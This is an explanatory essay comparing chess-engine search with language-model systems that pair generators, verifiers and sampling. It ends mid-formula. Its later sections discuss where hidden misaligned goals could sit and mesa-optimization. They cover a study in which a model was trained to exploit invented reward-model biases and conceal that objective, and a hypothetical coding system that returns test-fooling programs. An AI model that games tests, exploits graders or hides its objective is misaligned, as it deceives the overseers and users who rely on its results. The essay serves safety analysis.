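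Lean only confirms that a step is valid, and a valid step may lead nowhere, just as a legal chess move may lose the game. AlphaProof therefore also needs a learned estimate of which partial proofs are promising. Errors in this estimate can waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but they can't make an invalid proof pass Lean's check.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The results got worse when its developers removed the loop that builds on earlier programs, and also when they used only a smaller language model to suggest changes. Both the search and the quality of the model therefore matter. Without the evaluator, the system would have no way to choose which programs to keep.

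### Taking the checker away

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested language models with and without a checker on 600 chess positions that lead to mate in up to three moves. Without the checker, a model had ten separate tries, and Tang counted a success if any was right. With it, a program rejected each illegal or weak move and told the model why before it tried again, up to ten times.

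| Model | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama 3B (general) | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B (general) | 0.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base (trained on chess texts) | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |

RedPajama's rise from 2.0% to 21.2% comes from the feedback rather than from better selection, because counting any correct try as a success already assumes a perfect verifier. Much of the rise is probably just from learning which moves are legal, since RedPajama found a legal move in 50.8% of positions with ten separate tries and in 95.3% with feedback.

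Tang's experiment is poor evidence for Tang's conclusion that combining a general model with a verifier is a flexible alternative to training the model on chess, though that may be true in other fields. The verifier is Stockfish, which solves practically all of these puzzles by itself in a twentieth of a second. In a position with about 30 legal moves, ten different moves chosen at random would include the best one about a third of the time. RedPajama with feedback does no better, so the model seems to contribute little beyond suggesting moves for Stockfish to judge.

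ChessGPT, by contrast, has some chess ability, and ten separate tries more than doubled its success rate. It did much worse with feedback than with separate tries, perhaps because the added text was unlike anything in its training data. For this model, the checker is more useful for choosing among finished answers than for commenting on them.

### Which part has which ability?

Two substitutions help separate the model's contribution from the checker's. The first replaces the model with a random generator and keeps the checker. The second keeps the model but picks one of its samples at random instead of using the checker.

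In Tang's experiment, replacing RedPajama with random legal moves would probably not reduce the number of puzzles solved, so the ability to solve them lies in the checker. By contrast, a model that solves a problem in 80% of its samples would still usually succeed if one of its samples were picked at random, so that ability lies mostly in the model.

Hard proofs can be found reliably only by combining the language model with the checker. Lean's checker can't find a proof by itself, and random text would practically never contain a valid one for it to accept. But if the model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 samples, picking a sample at random will almost always give an invalid one. The model writes the proof, the checker verifies it, and the search determines how many attempts this takes. As with the network and search in a chess engine, any percentage split of the credit would depend on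 which part was added first.

As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, the result also depends on the amount of search. If a solution has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sample, a system that draws ten samples will rarely find it, but one that draws 10,000 almost always will.

Training can also move an ability from one part of a system to another. Before Sun and colleagues trained their model, it could not solve the robot puzzles even with 128 samples and a test suite to pick out any correct program. They then used the test suite to guide training, and afterwards the model could write correct programs without running the tests.

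## How far does the comparison with chess hold?

When a chess search reaches checkmate, the result is certain, whatever the network predicted. Most requests to a language model have no equivalent, since no program can confirm that a business plan is sound or that a summary kept the important points. This is probably the biggest difference between chess engines and language models.

### Answers without a checkmate

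*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, compares training with an exact checker to training on human preferences. A checker gives a reward with little noise, but correct answers may be rare, so the main difficulty is finding them. When training on preferences, it is estimating quality from noisy judgements. The review adds that even exact checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. For example, code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. Where no adequate reference answer exists, developers can replace the exact check with a learned one, as in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026).

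This makes it harder to show that search repairs a network's faults. Sandmann and colleagues could count the repairs in Leela because every puzzle had a known solution. Suppose a system draws 64 answers instead of 8, and the reward model's top score goes up. The answers may have improved, or the larger sample may contain an answer that the reward model overrates. To find out which, an inspector needs separate evidence, such as experts' grades for some of the answers.

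Chess also has exact rules, which give the search a short list of legal moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^120 possible 24-token passages, which equals Shannon's estimate of the number of variations in a whole game of chess. Nearly all of those passages are nonsense that the model would never write, so the count exaggerates the problem. Still, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek gave the size of this space as one reason why Monte Carlo tree search failed to improve its reasoning model in training. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a model to estimate the value of each partial answer, which the search needs, and this seems the more serious problem. Tree search could still help a finished system that already had a good value model.

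*DeepSearch* (2025) did build tree search into this kind of training. Its designers had to choose what counts as a node, whereas the rules of chess determine this for an engine. They chose pieces of 256 tokens, so an answer of up to 16,384 tokens was at most 64 nodes deep. Longer pieces gave a narrower tree that was less likely to contain a correct solution. Node counts from two language-model systems are therefore comparable only if their nodes are similar in size.

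### One set of weights for everything

An engine's search program is short enough to read, and reading it lets us make some firm predictions. A program that tries every legal move can't miss a checkmate in one, however bad its network is. A chain of thought has no such guarantee. *ChessArena* (2025) shows a position in which DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, had a checkmate in one and chose a mediocre move. Newer models may well find the checkmate, but still no code makes them consider every alternative.

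In a chain of thought, the same weights propose a step, judge it and decide when to stop. If a flaw in the weights leads the model to write a bad step, the same flaw may lead it to accept that step when checking. Leela's policy and value outputs also share most of a network, and in the forgotten puzzles (where the network finds the winning move in a middle layer and then drops it) both are usually wrong about the starting position. The search program avoids relying on that first judgment by making the move on its board and having the network evaluate the new position. A chain of thought can also work out the consequences of a step, but the model may not do this, and when it does, it has to write the new position itself.

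When a model reasons in a chain of thought, an inspector also can't run the most useful experiment in computer chess, which is to keep the network and replace the search. The nearest substitutes are to shorten or edit the text. The text is easy to read, but it is not the program that produced the answer, and reading it doesn't show how faithfully it reflects the model's computation.

### Learning from what the search found

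The two kinds of system look most alike in training, where both networks guide a search and then learn from its results. Sandmann and colleagues set out this parallel in an appendix. Leela's policy learns from the visit counts of a search through a tree of positions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the tree consists of tokens, each chain of thought the model writes is one complete path through it, and training favours the paths that end in a correct answer.

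Sandmann and colleagues use this parallel to suggest why reinforcement learning on language models took so long to work. If every sampled chain fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so the method needed pretrained models that sometimes succeed. AlphaZero could start from random play, presumably because even a chess game between two random players has a result.

The parallel is weaker for correcting the network's mistakes. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela's search gives the right move nearly all the visits because it passes the high values of later positions back to that move. Independently sampled chains of reasoning do not share information this way, so a correct one appears only as often as the model's own probabilities allow. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) likewise notes that a policy can improve only on attempts it has already sampled. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that training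 would rarely correct a bias like Leela's caution in a reasoning model, because the model would rarely get a reward on the problems the bias makes it get wrong.

Whether this is true depends on how unlikely the right steps are. Suppose a solution needs one unlikely step, which the model gives a probability of 12%, about what Leela's network gave the rook sacrifice on g4. If the rest is easy, eight samples will include a success 64% of the time, and training can correct the bias. But if the solution needs three such steps, only about one chain in 580 gets all three right, and roughly 99% of groups of eight contain no success. A tree search could still make progress, because it would visit the first step more often if the value after it was good, even before finding the other two. The claim is therefore convincing for long solutions with several unlikely steps, but too strong for solutions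 with only one.

The comparison also understates what a single chain can do. A model can notice a contradiction in its own text and go back, although the bias that led to the wrong step may also keep it from noticing the contradiction. Developers can also add the correction missing from the usual training methods, as DeepSearch did by including tree search in training.

If a model answers without search, nothing corrects the error when its late layers override a right answer. Sandmann and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which language models had the right answer in their middle layers and lost it in the late ones. False examples in the prompt caused this in one study, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, caused it in the other. Nobody has yet shown whether the same thing happens to solutions in mathematical reasoning.

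### Search without an opponent

Chess search assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player. If the evaluator overrates a move, one strong reply is enough to expose the mistake, which is how the engine rejected the knight capture that left its queen hanging. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score without any such test. A developer who wants something like an opponent has to add one, such as a second model that checks each answer for errors.

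Assuming an opponent, as chess engines do, is not appropriate for every task, though. Someone who asks for a recipe is not trying to make the answer fail, and a system that judged every recipe by how it would turn out for the worst possible cook would reject most good ones. But the worst case is the right one to consider for code that attackers will probe.

Planning is also easier without an opponent, because a planner can start from the goal and work backwards. In chess, this works only if the opponent's replies are forced. Some of the clearest evidence of planning inside networks comes from those that write rhymes or solve a box-pushing puzzle, tasks with no opponent.

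### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). After a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features that each respond to a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

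These features also influenced the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

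Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the activations of a single token at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In one model, the ending of a line changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

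*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead to it. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, passed an easy version of this test. Asked to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because features for "accountant" were active. On couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could change the larger models' rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the old lines did.

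Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, offer a likely explanation for the disagreement. In the largest models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the layer where this worked best, 63% of the lines took the new rhyme. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, the replacement did almost nothing, because the model got the rhyme from the last word of the first line when it needed to produce the rhyming word. Changing the activations at that last word, as Maar and colleagues often did, will change the rhyme whether or not the model planned it at the line break.

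Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar replacement in small models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where Lindsey and colleagues' result applies, not as refuting it.

The causal evidence for a plan at the line break therefore comes from two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. Both are far behind the best current models, which may plan more, although the 70-billion-parameter result shows that size alone is not enough. A generator's first proposal can already contain some look-ahead, as Leela's does, so an inspector who turns off the outer search does not remove all look-ahead from the system.

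### A search inside the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a network that plays it well with no search program and no built-in model of what its moves will do. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly, here three times before each move. In earlier work, its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it was given extra rounds of computation at the start, much as a chess engine benefits from a larger search budget.

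Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from the network's activations, where it would push each box. The probes showed the network building several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, it began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the network's moves changed accordingly.

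Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism in the weights. Some parts of the network act as maps of the board, each for one direction. A high value on a square means that a box there will go that way. The planning then works roughly like this:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
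2. At each round, fixed patterns of weights extend the paths by a few squares.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Erasing what these maps had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the network's other channels cut it by 10.5%. The researchers also improved the search directly by multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend paths. A network trained on 10×10 boards then solved a 40×40 level.

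This is search by most definitions, and the researchers found it by studying the network alone. They could do so because the whole decision happened inside the network. In the chess cases, part of the decision happened outside the network, so inspecting individual components was misleading.

However, the search and the evaluator are much harder to separate than in a chess engine, because the same values record both a path and how promising it is. Training penalised every step, but these values contain no penalty for length, so an inspector looking only for a score that favours short paths would not find one. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects to the box first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that searches for actions that do well by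 some internal standard.

The Sokoban network is probably a better model for a chain of thought than for a language model's single pass. The network can apply the same weights repeatedly, as a search program reuses its code. A transformer runs each layer once per token, so it has to write more tokens to repeat a computation.

### Is reasoning search at all?

*Reasoning is not search*, a forum post by a chess player, argues that tree search is a poor model of how people reason. The author's example is a combination from an online game that began with a rook move to open an attack on the enemy king. Most rook moves allowed a queen check followed by a bishop move that closed the line, so the author looked for rook moves that prevented this defence, found three, and chose one that sacrificed the rook. Later, the author needed a rook move that would cut the enemy queen off from a particular square,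 and only one did. At each stage, the author first worked out what the move had to achieve and then looked for moves that achieved it, with very little calculation of alternatives.

A commenter objected that alpha-beta search also skips most alternatives once it has found a good move, and that with good enough move ordering it would hardly need a tree. The author replied that people narrow the options using the structure of the particular problem, which may be new to them, whereas engines rely on structure present in every game. Engines still examine orders of magnitude more positions than people do.

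People and engines do prune very differently, as the reply says, but the example does not fully support the post's title. Finding three suitable moves and choosing among them is still a search, though the constraint kept it small. The example is also one player's account of their own thinking, and good players may not notice how many bad moves they never consider.

The argument is a good reason not to expect a search tree in every language model's chain of thought. A model working on a maths problem can write that the answer must be even, which rules out half the candidates without listing any of them. Someone who measured search by counting the alternatives in the text would miss this.

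### Which systems are most like an engine?

Some language-model systems resemble a chess engine much more closely than others. The table lists three common designs from most to least similar, with an engine at the top for comparison.

| System | What proposes | What judges | What decides when to stop | How later results correct earlier choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | Move rules or policy | Evaluator, plus exact rules | Search program | Scores pass back through the tree |
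| Exact checker with outer search | Language model | Checker, often with a learned score for partial solutions | Search program | Scores or feedback guide further attempts |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Language model | Reward model | Fixed number of samples | They do not |
| One long chain of thought | Language model | The same model | The same model | The model may revise its own text |

AlphaProof, which searches for proofs that an exact program can check, closely resembles a chess engine. An inspector can replace the model, the search or the learned score for partial proofs and measure what changes. Any proof the checker accepts is valid, even if the model that wrote it has serious flaws. As Tang points out, training a model on a checker's results only makes correct answers more likely, so the guarantee holds only if the system still uses the checker when it runs.

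Best-of-n sampling with a reward model is like a chess engine that looks one move ahead and has no rule for checkmate. Its parts are still easy to separate, and lessons from chess about testing each part with and without the others carry over well. Lessons about how search corrects mistakes carry over less well, because the final choice depends on the reward model's score, which is itself a learned estimate.

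One long chain of thought is the least like an engine and has more in common with the Sokoban network. An inspector can still vary the search budget by limiting the length of the text, but can't test the search and the judge separately.

Many practical systems fall between a chess engine and a single chain of thought. A coding agent, for example, may reason in text, run tests, read the results and try again. If the surrounding program returns only code that passes the tests, the agent is fairly close to an engine. If the model can skip the tests or disregard a failure, the agent is closer to a single chain of thought.

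## Which part of the system could carry a misaligned goal?

Suppose a programmer secretly wants a chess engine to keep as many pawns on the board as possible while still appearing to play to win. The programmer could put this goal in the evaluator, the policy, the rule that picks the final move, or the way these parts fit together. A language-model system with a generator, a verifier and a search program could carry a hidden goal in the same four places. Training or a careless design choice can also produce the same consistent bias unintentionally.

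### The evaluator and the generator

The simplest way to give a chess engine a misaligned goal is to have its evaluator add a bonus for every pawn on the board. The search then favors lines in which no pawns are captured, even though nothing in the search code looks odd. With a small bonus, the engine would still win most of its games. The bonus would affect its choice of move mainly in positions where two moves are about equally good.

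In a language-model system, the equivalent is a reward model that scores the wrong thing. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) lists habits that language models can pick up from flawed reward models, including sycophancy, overly long answers, and answers that are more convincing to people but no more accurate. If a reward model overrates long answers, a system that always returns the top-rated answer will steadily produce long ones. This makes the system misaligned, even though the reward model contains no plan to make answers longer.

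A policy can serve the pawn goal even if the evaluator scores every position correctly. Suppose the policy gives each pawn exchange a probability of 0.01%. With c set to 2, the formula for Monte Carlo tree search gives an untried move with that probability an exploration bonus of only about 0.006 after 800 visits. Lc0 also penalises untried moves, so its search would almost never try the exchange, and the evaluator would rarely get to score it, unless the other moves turned out badly. Stockfish is safer in this respect because its search starts from the full list of legal moves, although its pruning rules can still drop some of them.

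A generator can leave out options in the same way. If none of 64 answers to a medical question recommends seeing a doctor, even a perfect verifier can't return one that does. The generator can also slant every option a little. If all 64 business plans rely on the same supplier, picking the cheapest plan still favours that supplier.

### The selection rule and the combination

Engines often change their preferred move as they search deeper. A rule that stops the search as soon as the preferred move keeps all the pawns would therefore favour pawn-keeping moves without changing any scores. A language-model system would have a similar fault if it kept sampling until an answer agreed with the user. Such rules are usually short pieces of code, so a misaligned goal would be hard to hide in them. In one long chain of thought, however, the model's weights determine when to stop, and there is no separate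 rule to read.

Sometimes a system fails even though no single part is at fault. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer correctly gave many winning moves nearly the same score, and picking the move with the highest score is a sensible rule, but the two together could leave a won game unfinished.

A language-model example would be a coding system that keeps sampling programs until one passes the tests. On one task, the model might be unable to write a correct program, but about one in 1,000 of its attempts might be a program that detects the tests and prints the expected outputs. With a limit of 5,000 attempts, the system would return such a program more than 99% of the time. An inspector who read 100 of the model's attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no cheating. The tests might also look fine, since they reject almost every wrong program, and stopping at the first success is normal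 practice.

### Hand-written and learned search

Training can also produce a search inside the network, with its own standard for a good result. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard terms for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

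Training is an optimizer too, since it searches for weights that do well on a training objective. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, the term that Taufeeque and colleagues applied to their Sokoban network. Designers then have two separate problems, which are making the training objective match what they intend (outer alignment) and making the network's own objective match the training objective (inner alignment).

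In AlphaZero, programmers wrote the search, and a trained network supplies the scores and move probabilities that guide it. An inspector therefore knows which output the search is designed to maximise. In a mesa-optimizer, training produces both the search and its objective, so an inspector would have to identify both.

Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search to be most useful in varied environments. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. Each situation then gets

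(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As an invented example, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of internal search cost 100. With 10 situations, the total is 100 − 9x, so the best network does no search. With 1,000 situations, it is 1 + 0.9x, so the best network does as much search as training can afford, which is 10 bits. Learned rules have to cover every situation in advance, while a search only has to deal with the one at hand.

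They suggested that hand-written search could reduce this pressure, because the network has less need to search for itself if the program already runs Monte Carlo tree search. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, since adding a fixed amount of outside search leaves the best x unchanged. It also depends on the assumption that extra search is worth less when there is already plenty.

They also saw a possible benefit for inner alignment. If developers train an evaluator only to predict the training objective and leave the search to a fixed program, training penalises a wrong prediction even when it happens to lead to good behaviour. They added that the evaluator could still be wrong in situations unlike its training data.

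### Does outside search really reduce the pressure?

Evidence from chess supports part of this expectation. In Braun's engine, each increase in search added less strength than the one before. So a little look-ahead inside the network probably adds less strength during play when the search outside it is deep.

During training, however, the policy in an AlphaZero-style engine has to predict the search's choices in a single pass. The outside search can't help with that prediction, but look-ahead inside the network can, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela's network. So a hand-written search may reduce the network's need to look ahead during play, but training the network to predict that search may still reward look-ahead. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) doubts that AlphaZero's policy searches, but suggests that a network trained to imitate a search might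 fail in similar ways in new situations.

That post also argues that the pressure for learned search is weak. A search can be a very short program, but ordinary training doesn't strongly favour short programs. It adjusts a network with a fixed amount of computation, and any computation used to compare candidates can't be used for better rules of thumb. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) adds that a transformer can't reuse a layer within one pass, so it would have to learn a separate copy of its evaluation step for each place the search needs it. The post allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. The Sokoban network fits this exception fairly well, and its repeated layers avoid the transformer's problem.

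In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of part of the 2019 paper, one reader argued that a large enough collection of learned rules could play chess well without search. Another proposed a game in which players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. The first bit of the string after ten turns decides the winner. No rule of thumb seems likely to help in this game, so a player has to try out the possibilities. The first reader agreed, but had more realistic tasks in mind. Ruoss and colleagues later trained a transformer that reached grandmaster level against humans without a search program, although this doesn't settle whether the network looks ahead internally.

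Another objection in that discussion, which matters more for language models, is that search works in new situations only if the system can predict the consequences of its options and judge them accurately. AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of chess to work out the position after each move, but a program that searches over business plans has only a model's guesses about what would happen. Its search may therefore contribute less to its performance, and the network more.

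A direct test would be to train the same network with and without an outside search, then compare the look-ahead each version learns to do internally. Without such a test, the 2019 expectation is reasonable for a network whose outputs are only used to guide a search, but doubtful for one that also learns to imitate the search's results.

### Plans that exploit the grader

The search's objective can cause trouble even if the search stays outside the network. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 against building an AI that looks for plans that a grader will score as highly as possible. Every realistic grader overrates some plans. An AI whose only goal is a high score has a reason to look for those plans, and the more plans it can consider, the worse the errors it can find.

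Turner illustrates this with two children, one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and another who wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices what sways his mother's ratings and does more of that, and eventually he may impress her without working at all. The second child has no reason to look for such tricks. Turner thinks the problem arises even for a goal as simple as making diamonds, because the AI is aiming at the grader's opinion of a plan rather than at diamonds.

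The earlier choice between moves A and B is an example from chess. An engine that looks only one move ahead plays A and loses its queen. It picks A because the evaluator overrates that move and gives it the highest score. The engine needs no goal of fooling the evaluator to do this.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that this is a real danger but not that it rules out graders. He made two main points:

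- Giving an AI the right goal directly can go wrong too. A child whose parents meant to teach him hard work might learn to value difficulty instead, and then take harder and harder courses and fail them.
- A grader doesn't have to be perfect. It has to be good enough that this particular AI can't find the errors that remain.

Turner replied that an AI with roughly the right values would try to avoid its own mistakes, while one that aims for a high score from a grader would look for the grader's mistakes. Shah was not convinced by this distinction, because an AI with slightly wrong values would also pursue whatever it overvalues.

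The argument is most convincing for a powerful system that can tailor its plans to the grader. It is weaker for best-of-n sampling when n is small and the generator was never trained against the reward model. Picking one answer out of 64 is only six bits of selection, and all 64 come from the model's normal range of answers. The system will favour answers that the reward model mistakenly overrates, but it doesn't generate answers to exploit those mistakes. Training the generator against the same reward model removes much of this protection.

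### Redirecting the search

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes using a learned search instead of preventing it. If researchers had very good tools for reading networks, they could find the search process inside an AI and the AI's internal concept of the goal they want, such as following the user's intentions, then direct the search toward that concept. That would solve inner alignment, because people would set the search's objective directly. They would still have to choose a good objective, and Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligent AI.

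The proposal assumes that the AI contains a general search process that accepts different goals, and that its internal concepts correspond to ones people use.

The search in a chess engine is easy to find because it is in a separate file. Someone could replace Stockfish's evaluator with one that counts pawns, and the engine would start to play for pawns. But a commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that Stockfish is fast partly because of shortcuts that only make sense for an engine that plays to win. Those shortcuts would cause errors in a search for pawns, and the endgame tables would be useless. With Leela, the old goal would continue to influence play through the policy, which would still propose moves that are good for winning, so the search would rarely try moves that keep pawns but lose the game.

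Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. He also expected a general search to break a problem into smaller ones and call itself on each. Only the outermost goal would then need to change.

Shah thought this design possible but unlikely. He argued that real systems have to save computation, so they will probably consider a limited number of plans and use specialised rules to produce them. Even if a system compared a million plans, how it generated them might matter most. Changing the standard for choosing among them would not necessarily make good plans available.

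The Sokoban network partly supports each side. Taufeeque and colleagues located and modified its learned search. But the network doesn't store its standard for a good path separately from the paths, so it has no separate part where a new goal could be inserted. NicholasKees and janus had warned of this difficulty. In hand-written search, the target has a known form, such as an evaluation function, but nobody knows in advance what form it takes in learned search.

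### How a reward model's faults can move into the generator

An evaluator's fault can outlast the evaluator if the generator learns from its scores. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic deliberately produced a strong version of this problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, began by inventing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models were said to prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and to penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The training had three main stages:

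1. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and paper abstracts that described the errors as real.
2. They trained it on example answers that exploited 47 of the errors.
3. They used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually had those 47 errors.

After this training, the model exploited the 47 errors much more often, as expected. It also exploited the other five more often, although the second and third stages had never rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that it hadn't simply learned 47 separate habits.

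A further test used errors that appeared nowhere in training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models rate unnecessary code blocks highly, and asked about a different article. The model sometimes added a code block to its answer. It followed preferences attributed to reward models more often than those attributed to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so general suggestibility can't fully explain the result. Versions trained without the invented documents exploited the held-out and new errors much less. The model seems to have learned something close to "do what reward models rate highly" and combined it with what it had read about them.

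This is very similar to Turner's first child. Replacing the reward model would not fix this problem either. A better one might reject some of the bad answers when the system runs, but the generator would still write them.

The experiment shows that this kind of transfer is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common, because the researchers explicitly told the model about the errors and also trained it to conceal its objective. The result doesn't depend on a single model, since Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have released another that exploits reward-model biases and hides this. In ordinary training, there is better evidence for a simpler kind of transfer, in which a model picks up particular habits such as flattery.

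AlphaZero's training could spread a bias from the value output to the policy in a similar way. If the value output overrated positions with many pawns, the search would visit them more often, and the policy would learn to propose the moves that lead there. Correcting only the value output later would leave the policy biased. In chess, the results of games limit this bias because the value output learns from them, and an engine that overvalues pawns will lose some games. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such correction if the people who supplied the preferences share its bias.

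### What inspecting each part can rule out

An inspector can check an evaluator for a suspected bias by having it score pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the same answer with and without flattery. If the scores match across many pairs, a large bias of that kind is unlikely on similar inputs. The test can't rule out biases that nobody thought to check, or errors on the unusual inputs that a strong search might find. It also provides no evidence about a generator that learned from an earlier evaluator.

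A single sample can show that a generator sometimes proposes a given option, but it is harder to show that it never makes a rare bad proposal. If 3,000 samples contain none, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, but a system that draws thousands of samples per task could still produce one. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompts the inspector tried. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave the example of an AI trained on mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. An AI that heads for the exit and one that heads for the arrow behave identically until someone moves the arrow.

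Looking inside the generator could in principle tell those two apart. In Anthropic's experiment, the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only talk to the model failed to find it in more than 70 hours of combined work. But failing to find a goal inside a network is weak evidence that it has none, because, as NicholasKees and janus point out, the network may represent the goal in a form the probe can't detect.

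The selection rule is the easiest part to check for a misaligned goal. If it is a short program, an inspector can read all of it and rule out a preference written there. But when the model itself decides which answer to keep or when to stop, the inspector has to study the generator.

No combination of these checks would reliably catch the coding system that returns programs written to fool its tests. To find that fault, an inspector has to run the whole system on tasks it can't solve properly, with as many attempts as it will have in real use. A smaller search budget can hide a bad goal, not only a rare bad answer. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that behaves well only because it hasn't yet found the more complicated strategy that serves its real objective better. It might find that strategy with more search.

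## What does choosing the best of many samples do to a flaw?

Rare flaws, such as programs written to fool their tests, follow the same formula as rare correct answers. The chance that a flaw appears at least once among n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a flaw appears in each sample with probability 0.001. A tester who draws 100 samples has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. If a system uses the same generator but draws 1,000 samples per task, and its verifier scores the flawed output above everything else, it returns the flawed output 63% of the time.

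How often the flaw gets through also depends on where the verifier ranks it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output, assuming that no two outputs get the same score:

F^n − (F − p)^n

Here F is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than the output in question. All n samples score that low with probability F^n, and subtracting (F − p)^n removes the cases where the output itself never came up. For a flaw with p = 0.001, this gives:

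| Samples | Flaw gets the top score | 1% of samples score higher | Half of samples score higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

The flaw in the third column is most common at around 100 samples. With 1,000 samples it is rarer than in the generator alone, because a higher-scoring answer nearly always turns up. A tester who tries only the largest number of samples could therefore miss a flaw that users see with fewer.

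A sound verifier makes the system safer than its generator. Suppose 10% of a generator's answers are unsafe and the verifier scores every safe answer above every unsafe one. With four independent samples, the system returns an unsafe answer only when all four are unsafe, which happens in one of every 10,000 tasks on average. In practice some tasks are harder than others, so the improvement is smaller. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. The arm's policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. With an accurate simulator, the share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 4.5% with 75. Some violations remained, partly because the simulator looked only five control steps ahead and good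 progress could outweigh a predicted violation.

### How far does best-of-n move the outputs?

Researchers usually measure the effect of selection on a model's outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then average over the outputs that the system now returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The usual formula for best-of-n is

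log n − (n − 1)/n

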